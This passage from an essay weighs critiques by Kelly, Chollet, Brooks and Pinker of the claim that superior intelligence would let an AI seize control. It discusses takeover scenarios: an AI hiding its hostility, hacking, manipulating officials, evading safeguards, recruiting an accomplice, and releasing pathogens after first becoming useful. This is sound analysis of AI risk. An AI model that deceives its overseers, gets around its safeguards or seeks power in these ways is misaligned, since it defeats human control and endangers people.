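His evidence that clever observers need little data is weaker. In one study, half of the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, which holds about 168 bits of information. But they had all seen pictures of Napoleon before, so they only needed enough information to pick out his face from memory. They would have learned very little from such a portrait of a man they had never heard of, and an AI studying an unfamiliar disease would have the same problem.

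Anissimov argues more convincingly about the speed of experiments. He proposes running them faster, running many at once, making them smaller and choosing them better. Laboratory robots could already test 1,536 compounds in one cycle, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. An AI could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber thousands of times, instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. He thinks a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

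The last of these ideas matters most, because running experiments side by side does not help when each depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of experiments, each taking three weeks and followed by four weeks of analysis. It would take 140 weeks. An AI that did the analysis instantly would still need 60 weeks. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only five rounds, it would finish in 15. Better thinking would then have made the project more than nine times faster, even though each round of experiments still took three weeks. However, the AI can't finish in less time than one round takes, and it can't know in advance that five rounds will be enough.

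Anissimov also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers appeared within six years. He estimates that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. That is far less than the ten-million-fold speedup he imagines for digital minds, and the governments that achieved the wartime gain already controlled the factories and the budgets. Anissimov says an AI could likewise "amass a large amount of resources," but the critics want an explanation of how it would get them.

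Anissimov and Kelly disagree less about simulation than they seem to. Anissimov agrees that physical experiments must confirm a model, but says an AI could use any confirmed part at full speed from then on. Engineers now design massive bridges by routine calculation from known laws. Anissimov is right about fields like this, and Kelly is right about fields whose laws we don't know. The DNA story depends on molecular machinery being more like bridges than like aging, which we understand less well.

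### Slow discovery is compatible with control

Kelly's arguments are strongest against people who expect instant results. He denies that there will be instant discoveries in the minute, hour, day or year a smarter machine appears, but says AI will certainly accelerate discovery significantly. If he is right about both, a machine that needed ten years to gain control would still do so if nobody stopped it in that time, and a project that made discoveries five times as fast as everyone else could come to dominate even if each discovery took months.

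Kelly's examples are also harder than a takeover has to be. Ending aging requires new discoveries about the body, but an AI could steal money, break into computers or win over officials using methods that already work for people. Of Bostrom's six superpowers, Kelly's objection applies most to technology research, while hacking and social manipulation hardly depend on slow experiments.

Delay still matters, because it gives other people time to act. In Bostrom's example, the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the leader needed three years of experiments to build a decisive weapon, it would have to hide a laboratory all that time, and for most of it would face a rival about as intelligent as itself. So Kelly gives us good reason to doubt a sudden takeover through secret inventions. To rule out a slower one, he would have to show that rivals or governments would use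 the extra time well, which he doesn't try to do in these two essays.

### Chollet's first step: no problem-solver is general

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, goes further than Kelly. In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), he argues that intelligence never belonged to the individual thinker. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, Yudkowsky quotes the essay passage by passage and responds. He says he is testing only whether Chollet's arguments are valid, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Even if all his objections are correct, they show only that Chollet hasn't proved such an explosion impossible.

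Chollet begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He concludes that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that humans, like octopuses, are specialized in the problem of living as their own kind of animal.

Coin flips show why the theorem is true. If every possible sequence of 1,001 flips is equally likely, then a thousand heads are as likely to be followed by heads as by tails, because two sequences begin that way, one ending in heads and one in tails. Someone who has watched a thousand heads therefore has an even chance of guessing the next flip, the same as someone who has watched nothing. This holds for any other first thousand flips, so no method of prediction can beat guessing on average.

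In our world, a coin that lands heads a thousand times running is almost certainly biased, and a sensible method will take advantage of that. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely to begin with. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is:

(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

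After 150 heads and 75 tails, this comes to 151/227, or about two-thirds. Someone who knew from the start that the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time would predict better at first, but the rule becomes nearly as accurate within a couple of hundred flips, and it works equally well for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A person is more general than the rule. If heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, a person will notice and predict every flip, whereas Laplace's rule only yields the estimate that heads comes up a third of the time. Yudkowsky considers Solomonoff induction more general than either. This idealized method can learn every pattern a short program could generate, but it requires far too much computation to run on any real computer.

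So some methods are more general than others in any world with patterns in it. The theorem gives patternless worlds the same weight as ours, so it has no bearing on how general a machine could become here. Chollet's first step therefore fails, and if it succeeded, it would also show that people are no better than octopuses at solving problems.

Yudkowsky says that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. This is a fair answer to the theorem, but it also fits Chollet's view that thought depends on culture, because no astronaut could have reached the Moon without the work of many other people.

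### A brain needs a body, an environment and a culture

Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean would survive more than a few days, since our brains come prepared for hands, a mouth and eyes in a moving head. Our brains also need an upbringing. Chollet admits the evidence is scarce, but says children who grow up in the wild never acquire human language or behavior afterwards. Even a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words.

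Chollet concludes that we can't make a mind as intelligent as we like by improving its brain, just as a factory can't raise its output by speeding up one conveyor belt. In a podcast interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he complains that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a property of the brain alone. He thinks it emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together.

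Yudkowsky says that neither he nor Bostrom ever claimed that a mind could solve problems independently of its environment, but he disputes how much it needs from that environment. The part of the brain that handles vision won't develop properly in an infant that never sees light, but that doesn't mean the light contains the design for vision. Evolution relies on whatever is always there. Human children always grow up among people, and we can't tell from their dependence on company how much of their intelligence comes from it. A mind may need some experience without needing decades of it. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that takes three days to learn to use an octopus body, a delay he doesn't think would matter.

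On culture, later developments favor Yudkowsky. Chollet wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape." A newly trained language model has had no childhood either, but it is in a much better position because its developers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing. In a 2026 essay on The Technium, Kelly himself says that anyone who distills the patterns in that writing also gets some of the patterns of human thinking.

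Whether intelligence needs a body is a harder question. Some philosophers think it doesn't, because we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. A critic in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* says this argument overlooks why people ask about bodies, which is that an intelligent being has to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. An AI can get some feedback from a computer terminal. But whether or not we call it intelligent, an AI with no equipment, money or helpers can't do much with what it has read, so Chollet's second step still holds in that form.

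Chollet also sees no sign that our environment offers more opportunities than our brains can use. Yudkowsky responds by asking whether technology will stand still for the next hundred years. If it keeps advancing because each advance makes the next one possible, he doesn't see why a more powerful mind couldn't make the whole series of advances much faster. Part of the answer is Kelly's earlier point that somebody has to build some of those advances before anyone can use them.

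### People with exceptional IQs do not take over

"Intelligence is not a superpower," Chollet writes. He argues that if the brain determined how well people solve problems, those with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. In the podcast he adds that Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who came across a big problem at the right time. Otherwise he might have stayed a patent clerk, and Chollet thinks many people alive today are equally gifted but have never come across such a problem.

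Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reply to the claim that geniuses don't solve problems previously thought unsolvable: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These examples refute that claim, but none of the three men ruled a country, so the examples don't show that geniuses gain control.

Yudkowsky himself replies that people differ far too little for comparisons between them to tell us about machines. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average, or ten thousand times faster. He also can't have had much mental machinery that other people lack. If a new ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favor the combination. Complex abilities therefore spread to the whole species or never get established. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees would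 have seen that even the cleverest never built a rocket, and might have concluded that no animal could.

He also argues that we can't learn from John von Neumann's life whether a machine with a vastly larger and faster brain could take control. We can easily imagine a world in which it could and another in which it couldn't, and von Neumann would have had much the same life in both.

This is a convincing reply to Chollet. The limits of human achievement don't set a limit for machines, and the game of Go provides an example. No person could reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat the masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself from scratch, in three days, to play far better than any human. However, Go has fixed rules, the program could play millions of practice games against itself, and a losing opponent couldn't respond by shutting it down. An AI can't practice a takeover against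 the real world in this way.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory in 2017, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, though not with its title. He expected that some algorithm would soon have an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, but didn't think this would matter much. Some individuals have had a profound influence on history, he argued, but typically not through intelligence alone. He gave the example of William James Sidis, a child prodigy who lived most of his adult life in obscurity. Barak's version of the third step is more defensible than Chollet's because he makes no claim about how far intelligence can go, only that influential people usually had other advantages too. An AI slightly cleverer than the cleverest person would have to acquire those advantages for itself. An AI that differed from us as much as we differ from chimpanzees might not need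 them, but studying prodigies can't settle whether it would.

### Civilization does the inventing

Chollet says that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He argues that no individual could build a superhuman AI, though civilization may eventually do it, over a long period and with billions of contributors. He infers that a superhuman AI could no more build its own successor than any of us could.

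Yudkowsky thinks this depends on a general rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilization has. He considers the rule plainly false and cites chess and Go programs as counterexamples. He also recalls a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four strong players. Yudkowsky suggests that adding people to a problem brings rapidly diminishing returns because they can share their thoughts only through slow human speech.

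Yudkowsky's counterexamples refute the rule, but part of Chollet's point still holds. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human knowledge of Go without learning from human games, but it relied on civilization for everything else, including the company that designed it and supplied its chips and electricity. An AI might similarly surpass us at designing AI while still depending on a company that could turn it off. To defy the company, it would first have to stop needing it. Yudkowsky replies that an AI able to design proteins at will could build whatever molecular machinery physics allows, and asks in what sense it would still depend on human culture. His reply brings back the DNA story and Kelly's question of who runs the experiments.

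Civilization is a good yardstick, and Bostrom himself uses it for three of his superpowers. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) makes the same complaint about tests that compare a machine with one person writing an essay or sitting an exam, since human intelligence is largely collective. But if people are powerful because they work in groups, machines could form groups too. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), an article in *Science*, accepts that intelligence is social and plural, and predicts that it will grow through societies of people and AI agents rather than one enormous mind. It reports that advanced models already simulate something like a conversation among several thinkers when they reason, and that this makes their reasoning more accurate. According to the article, AI researchers have barely begun to use a century of research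 on how hierarchy, division of labor and structured disagreement help human teams.

Barak made this point in 2017, when he wrote that scientific discovery would speed up if we could simulate people of merely average ability in greater numbers and at a higher speed. So Chollet's fourth step, though a good argument against a single brilliant AI working in isolation, is a poor one against a large population of AIs that share their work.

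### Whether bottlenecks keep progress linear

Finally, Chollet says self-improving systems are already all around us. Better robots make better robots, larger empires can conquer more land, and richer investors can invest more. None of these systems grows explosively, he argues, because whenever one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck, and the parts have more trouble coordinating. Science is his main example. He says physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although there were far more researchers and better tools. He concludes that self-improving systems progress at a roughly linear pace or level off.

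This is the weakest of Chollet's general claims. Money that earns a steady return grows exponentially, so his own example of investing counts against him. Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world economic output plainly refutes the claim. Intelligent agents often find ways around bottlenecks, or the world economy would have run out of wheat in the year 1200. Barak also disagrees with Chollet here. He thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and computers help physicists run simulations.

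Economic growth doesn't show that progress will be fast, however. An economy growing by 3 percent a year grows exponentially but takes more than 23 years to double. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees with Chollet that recent science has advanced at a linear pace, but he blames human bureaucracies and expects a single unified agent to do better. That is a guess about an agent nobody has seen, while Chollet's argument draws on the record of actual scientists. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find also supports Chollet, and it doesn't depend on all growth being linear.

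Yudkowsky and Chollet also disagree about what a limit would prove. Yudkowsky compares AI to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is hot enough to kill anyone nearby. He thinks it is a mistake to reason "bounded, therefore harmless." He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster because they would have to wait for their programs. Bottlenecks would then waste 95 percent of the extra speed, but the researchers would still do a year's work in about a week. The figure of 50 is invented, but the reasoning is sound. Chollet shows that bottlenecks exist, but to reassure us he would also need to show that they are tight.

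### What Kelly and Chollet say now

Chollet has since given up the idea that generality is meaningless. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he now defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. A system that has practiced chess extensively may be very skilled but have little intelligence. This definition allows one system to be more general than another, and is much closer to Yudkowsky's ranking of prediction rules than to the no-free-lunch argument.

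Chollet also devised a test of unfamiliar puzzles, ARC-AGI, to measure this kind of intelligence. Language models took four years to go from 0 to 5 percent on its first version. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent using a very large amount of computing power. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. The jump is hard to reconcile with steady linear progress, although the computing power it required fits his view that something other than intelligence is usually the limiting factor.

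He remained skeptical of the industry, and in 2025 he called the idea that OpenAI had practically built a machine equal to the human mind "absolutely clown shoes". He has also argued that learning efficiency has an upper bound, so raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and past a certain point further improvement makes little difference. He may be right, but he treats speed, memory and recall as separate from intelligence, and a machine could have much more of all three than we do. MIRI's imaginary scientists learned no more efficiently than human ones and were worrying only because they were fast.

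Kelly has changed his mind about some things too. Boing Boing reported in 2026 that, after rereading his 1994 book *Out of Control*, he said deep learning had "worked much better than anyone predicted". In 2017 he had argued that a mind that does everything could never match specialists. But in *Slop Style*, in late 2026, he admired AI music videos about scientific papers, which require a command of science, composing, lyrics, choreography and cinematography. He wrote that very few humans could even attempt this and called it a job for a superhuman. In what appears to be his reply to a reader early that year, Kelly admits that he had treated the singularity and an intelligence explosion as the same thing. He agrees that a "phase transition", a sudden change in how the world is organized, could come any day.

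Kelly still thinks that AI lacks an essential ability, which is to learn from its mistakes. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, from March 2026, he says this is largely why AI agents have not replaced human workers, since even a less intelligent person gets better at a job each day. The argument extends his criticism of thinkism from the laboratory to the office. It is weaker than his objection about cells, because developers could fix an AI's failure to learn on the job, but an AI would still have to wait for cells to metabolize.

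In essays from the fall of 2026, Kelly gives the argument that was missing in 2008 for why faster discovery wouldn't put anyone in control. In *Swarm Intelligence*, published on The Technium in October, he predicts that in 50 years AI will consist of countless interacting minds, many no smarter than an insect, and that no company or government will be able to control the whole. In another essay he says that no single AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. If so, an AI that tried to take over would have to overcome all the others as well as us.

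But Kelly also says that AI is now probably the most centralized it will ever be, because the best systems need data centers costing tens of billions of dollars, which only a few organizations can afford. He expects this to change because the cost of a given level of ability halves every six or seven months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of more than a hundred thousand in ten years, and individuals could train a model like today's best. Kelly admits that their AI would then be ten years old. He thinks it would meet 99 percent of their needs, but it might be little use against whoever had the newest one.

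## Brooks and Pinker: superintelligence imagined as magic

Kelly and Chollet describe what a mind needs besides thought. Rodney Brooks and Steven Pinker object instead that people who fear a superintelligence rarely say what it would be unable to do. Brooks ran a large computer science and AI laboratory at MIT and founded robotics companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Brooks (2017) describes seven habits of thought that lead to bad forecasts about AI, which he calls the "seven deadly sins". Four concern how fast AI improves and how people misread its successes. For instance, he recalls that the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 2003 to 2007, a rate that would have brought it to 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. The other three, on magic, Hollywood plots and slow deployment, bear on whether a thinking machine could get control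 of anything.

### What Newton would make of an iPhone

Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late 17th century to the present-day chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. It glows, plays church music and shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton wouldn't know how it worked, so he couldn't tell what it couldn't do. He might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and he might expect it to work forever, as a prism does, because he knew nothing about electricity or recharging.

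Brooks thinks any technology far enough beyond our own would baffle us, as ours would have baffled Newton. He quotes the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and adds that claims about magic are "no longer falsifiable". When he doubts that AI is dangerous, people tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which he says is "not an argument".

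Brooks is right that Newton couldn't see the phone's limits, but Newton could underestimate the phone as well as overestimate it. Brooks also asks whether Newton would guess that the phone could connect him to people anywhere in the world, and presumably he wouldn't. Someone who can't see a machine's limits has no more reason to call it weak than to call it all-powerful. Newton would also soon learn about the phone's limits, since the battery would run out within a day or so. People have now used powerful language models for several years and can measure much of what Brooks's opponents had to imagine.

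### Grumpy machines and old wiring

Brooks accuses people who predict an AI takeover of a mistake that filmmakers also make, which is to change one thing about the world and forget to change the rest. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective calls an almost perfect artificial human from a pay phone. Brooks says that before any machine wants to get rid of us, there will be less intelligent, belligerent ones, and before those, "really grumpy" ones. He expects people to adjust both the machines and their surroundings along the way.

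If Brooks is right, a superintelligence's best opportunities to take control would be gone by the time it appeared. Bostrom's AI wins partly because it has no intellectual peers, and it would gain much less from hacking if nearly equal systems were already guarding the world's computers. But Brooks assumes that machines will improve slowly enough for everyone else to keep up, which believers in an intelligence explosion deny. He also assumes that hostile machines will show their hostility. Bostrom's AI hides its intentions, and if people switched off every machine that seemed belligerent, those that hid their belligerence would remain.

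Brooks also argues against researchers who want mathematical proof that AI is safe. He points out that people have lived with horses for thousands of years without any theorems about them, although horses are stronger than we are and have desires of their own. The example is less reassuring about whether AI would take control, because humans ended up in charge of a stronger but less intelligent animal.

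The third mistake Brooks describes is to imagine that the world is already digital. Companies can change a website's code every hour because another copy of a program costs almost nothing. Physical equipment is expensive, so its owners keep it. In 2017 the US Air Force was still flying a version of the B-52 bomber introduced in 1961, and the launch system for its nuclear missiles relied on eight-inch floppy disks. New factories used a type of controller that dates from 1968. To change how one of these factories runs, consultants spend weeks working out what is there, and then teams of tradespeople rewire it. In one story about AI, a system commandeers the world's resources to make paper clips. Brooks calls this a "nutty fantasy" because there will be "people in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come."

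The obstacles in this objection are specific, and they apply however clever the machine is. The objection works best against plans in which an AI quickly takes over the physical economy. But much of the delay comes from owners who see no reason to replace something that works, and somebody who wanted weapons would have a reason. Brooks himself gives two examples of faster deployment in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). Germany first used the V-2 rocket in September 1944 and fired 3,172 armed ones in the eight months before the war ended. SpaceX's Falcon 9 had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, which Brooks says he did not foresee. Germany and SpaceX already had factories, workers and money. An AI would have to get these from somebody, but it might not need decades once it had them.

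Brooks generalizes the point about delay in his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, that hardware takes longer, and that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each needed over 50 years of large-scale use. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI, Brooks replied that the reader was mistakenly thinking "this time is different", but he gave no evidence that the cycles had stayed the same length. Even if the rule holds, it describes how long customers take to adopt a product. An AI seeking control would need access to certain important systems but could leave most of the economy unchanged.

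### An elixir, a demon and a brain in a vat

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker describes intelligence as a set of gadgets, each with the knowledge to pursue certain goals in certain domains. People have gadgets for finding food and making friends, and computers have others for simulating the climate or sorting accounts. He says that people who fear AI instead picture intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem.

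Pinker compares the imagined superintelligence to Laplace's demon, a mythical being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. He argues that a real mind has to learn about objects and people by engaging with them "one domain at a time", and no faster than events unfold. This is close to Kelly's criticism of thinkism. Pinker adds that reading the whole internet would not make a machine omniscient, because the internet is finite and there is no end of things to know.

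Language models have weakened part of this argument. A single system learned something about law, chemistry, cooking and programming from one enormous body of text, without engaging with each domain separately. But it learned mostly what people had already found out, and they had done that one domain at a time. A takeover would also require less knowledge than the demon has. An AI would need to know more than its opponents about the things that decided the contest, not about every particle.

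Scott Aaronson, who debated Pinker in 2022, argued that superintelligence makes sense even if intelligence cannot solve every problem, because we can imagine a mind like Einstein's running many times faster. This answers the complaint that the idea is incoherent, but a faster Einstein would still have to wait for equipment, like MIRI's imagined scientists who think a million times faster than humans. Pinker also discussed whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, an email exchange published by Hanania.

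Pinker's most important argument about turning intelligence into power is only a few lines long. He says that without human cooperation, an AI that tried to seize power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat." To improve itself, it would need faster processors, the infrastructure to run them and robots to act for it. He argues that it could get these only if its victims worked to give it control of "vast portions of the engineered world."

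Brooks's scorecard gives an everyday example. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The software can treat such a signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm. Staff couldn't keep up with the surge of requests, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo's cars can also find their way across a city but may be unable to leave if a passenger leaves a door open, so the company pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing it.

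Defenders can accept all of this and reply, like the forum author who answered Davis, that people will cooperate. AI 2027, a forecast published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, includes a scenario in which an AI exterminates humanity. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the scenario at length to mock it. In it, the AI waits until people believe it is safe. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and only then releases biological weapons. AI 2027 does not dispute that an AI needs a physical economy, but predicts that it will get one by being useful.

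Pinker thinks an AI would need control over much of industry, whereas the AI in Bostrom's scenario needs only one accomplice for its covert phase. Both may be right about different stages. One person can mix the contents of some vials, but an AI that then killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof and malevolent computer is not to build one. That is easy to follow if somebody proposes the whole machine at once, but much harder if companies give AI a little more access each year to save money.

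### Safety guards and the Y2K bug

Pinker also says that prophets of doom forget that a society's norms and institutions determine how people use a technology. Advanced countries have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom. They haven't done so, he says, because democratic governments lack the will and the means to impose such surveillance on people who are used to speaking freely. He also notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their highs in the first half of the 20th century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed their rules and designs. Pinker thinks it absurd to suppose that the same societies will suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

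His examples show that societies can tame technology, but they show what usually happens, and it takes only one AI with a decisive strategic advantage to take control. A single reckless project could therefore matter more than a hundred careful ones. Engineers also made cars and factories safer by learning from many accidents, each of which left almost everyone alive. They can do the same with AI if it fails in small ways first, as Brooks expects, but not if the first failure is a successful takeover.

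In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker compares the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, which was expected to make computers fail when their two-digit dates rolled over to 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong, even in countries and small businesses that had made no preparations. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* (2018), by Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, goes through much of that chapter of the book line by line. Torres says that the news report Pinker cites is more balanced than he is. It includes a US Senate finding that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 percent. Y2K is an awkward example for Pinker whether or not the danger was real, because programmers who take a warning seriously and fix their software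 are practicing the culture of safety that he praises.

Pinker answered a later article by Torres in a letter that appeared in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He complains that Torres offers no defense against his arguments about AI and merely appeals to authority, but he also appeals to authority himself when he says that most AI researchers dismiss the threat. He accuses those who spread fear of AI of a "two-step", in which they imagine a technology with no obvious safeguards and then announce that it needs them. He says that "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard" and that nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips.

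This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the paper clip story as a forecast, but it does less to show that the safeguards would work. Unlike a food processor, an AI with Bostrom's superpowers might look for a way around its safeguards, and it could be better at finding one than its engineers.

### Wanting control and getting it

Pinker is probably best known for a different argument, that intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate. Natural selection is competitive, so human brains combine reasoning with an urge to beat rivals and accumulate resources. A designed intelligence need not have that urge. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that Pinker repeated the same misunderstandings at a panel in Brussels in 2017, one of them minutes after Häggström had explained why it was wrong. Häggström had explained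 the instrumental convergence thesis, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed, and under which an AI need not enjoy power to seek resources for the sake of some other goal.

Others have made the same complaint. Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an Alignment Forum post, were surprised that Pinker had argued about AI for years without seeming to know this thesis. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists denies that experts fear an "alpha-male" AI. It compares the real worry to the danger people pose to ants, whose colonies we destroy because our goals differ from theirs, without hating them.

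Häggström's reply is good, but neither it nor the argument it answers establishes whether superior thinking would give a machine control. A machine might have no means of taking over the world even if it wanted to, and it might give enormous power to the people who used it even if it wanted nothing. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers the second possibility the more fundamental danger, and thinks that people have wrongly dismissed the risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. The comparison with ants also assumes that intelligence brings control, since people who destroy ant colonies already have shovels and other tools to do it with.

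### Whether anyone could refute the takeover claim

Bostrom's list of superpowers is more specific than the word "magic" suggests. He says what an AI would use each one for, and he sets thresholds that impressive systems can fail to meet. In his adapted essay, Pinker mocks the "superpowers" of transmuting elements and rewiring brains, but neither is on Bostrom's list.

Bostrom does leave the route to control open, and later writers have done the same. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell a story about an AI that releases a seemingly mild virus. The virus causes hundreds of rare cancers, which people then need the AI to cure. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they present this as only one possible scenario. A critic who proved that the virus wouldn't work would refute only that story, and Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that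 a superintelligence would think of something better.

Proponents can always answer that a superintelligence could find some way to take control, because that requires only one way to exist. Ruling out particular ways doesn't refute it. Such claims can be sensible. A bank assumes that there may be some way into its vault without waiting to see a burglar's plan, but banks also know of many actual burglaries. Brooks makes a similar point to a commenter who said that his arguments could equally be used to dismiss global warming. He replies that there has long been data on warming, but none on superintelligent machines.

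A defender might say that we expect to lose to a chess grandmaster even though we can't predict the moves. That expectation rests on the many games in which grandmasters have beaten weaker players who started with the same pieces. We have no such record of superintelligences attempting takeovers, and if Pinker is right about the vat, the machine would start with no means of acting on the world.

Brooks is right that the general claim can't be tested, but many of the steps it depends on can be. Researchers can check whether an AI can persuade people, break into well-defended networks or design a molecule that works the first time. Repeated failures would make a takeover seem less likely, and successes would make it seem more likely. The opposite claim, that no AI could gain control without people's help, is in one way easier to refute because a single counterexample would be enough, but that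 counterexample would be a disastrous takeover.

Critics of the claim still call it vague. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that their opponents in AI safety have "no standard argument to respond to" and no text that they all accept. But critics also object to detail. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker objects to long chains of reasoning that add "one dubious assumption after another". He opens his essay on AI 2027 with the heading "Really? Really?" Each added detail makes a story less probable, so the objection is reasonable against anyone who believes one scenario in full. It matters less against the general claim, which does not depend on details such as solar panels on the icecaps.

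AI 2027 at least gives dates, so events can prove it wrong. Pinker notes with some amusement that its authors' most likely year, 2027, was only six weeks away when he wrote. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030.

### Claims that AI has overtaken

Some of what Brooks and Pinker wrote depended on how limited AI was at the time. In 2017 Brooks said that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He added that a system able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee could not tell you whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Pinker wrote in 2019 that AI succeeded only on problems where "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary." All three statements are now false. AI systems write large programs, answer questions far harder than the one about the Frisbee, and prove theorems that mathematicians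 had tried and failed to prove.

Brooks and Pinker can no longer use these failings as evidence that a takeover is remote. But their arguments about old wiring, the brain in a vat and society's safeguards don't depend on machines being stupid, so progress in programming and mathematics does not refute them.

Brooks has graded his own predictions every January since he made them in 2018. In 2026 he concluded that they had held up well and that he had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic. He had correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would appear no earlier than 2023 and would come from work already published, though he says he had no idea it would be language models. He now sees "real progress" in coding assistants, which he calls a narrow use with a high impact. He still thinks that a language model produces text that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. He expects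 companies to compete over the next ten years on mechanisms that keep these models "boxed in", for example by stopping them from inventing legal precedents. This is easier than containing a model that is trying to escape.

Brooks is more dismissive of robots. He predicts that the hands of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036, and notes that current models run for minutes on a battery and need help to get up after a fall. By the middle of the year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) had settled two more forecasts early. He had predicted that nobody would deploy a robot before 2028 that could help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or one that could carry a package from a van into a house. He had seen no convincing demonstration of either.

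Brooks scores his own predictions, and many of them give only a "no earlier than" year, so they can fail only if the event comes early. Even so, his record supports Pinker's argument about the vat. Since 2017, machines have become far better at writing and programming, but no one has yet built a robot, even in a laboratory, that can cope with the clutter and stairs of an ordinary house.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, repeats that most doom scenarios are "preposterous" and declines a public debate with Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe us out at between one in five and one in three. In late November Pinker appeared on a podcast by Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic*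 magazine. The episode, Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), asks where such precise-sounding numbers come from. Pinker had given his answer in 2018, when he wrote that the stated probability of a very unlikely event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence", which is also true of an estimate close to zero.

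## Economists: scarce inputs hold back gains from cheap thinking

Pinker's brain in a vat can achieve nothing unless people cooperate with it. Economists treat thinking as one of several inputs to production, so they can ask how much more the world could produce if thinking became almost free while land, energy and machines did not. Many of them estimate a surprisingly small increase. Robin Hanson, who put his objections to Bostrom directly, began instead by asking how one small project could outgrow everybody else combined.

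### One project against the world

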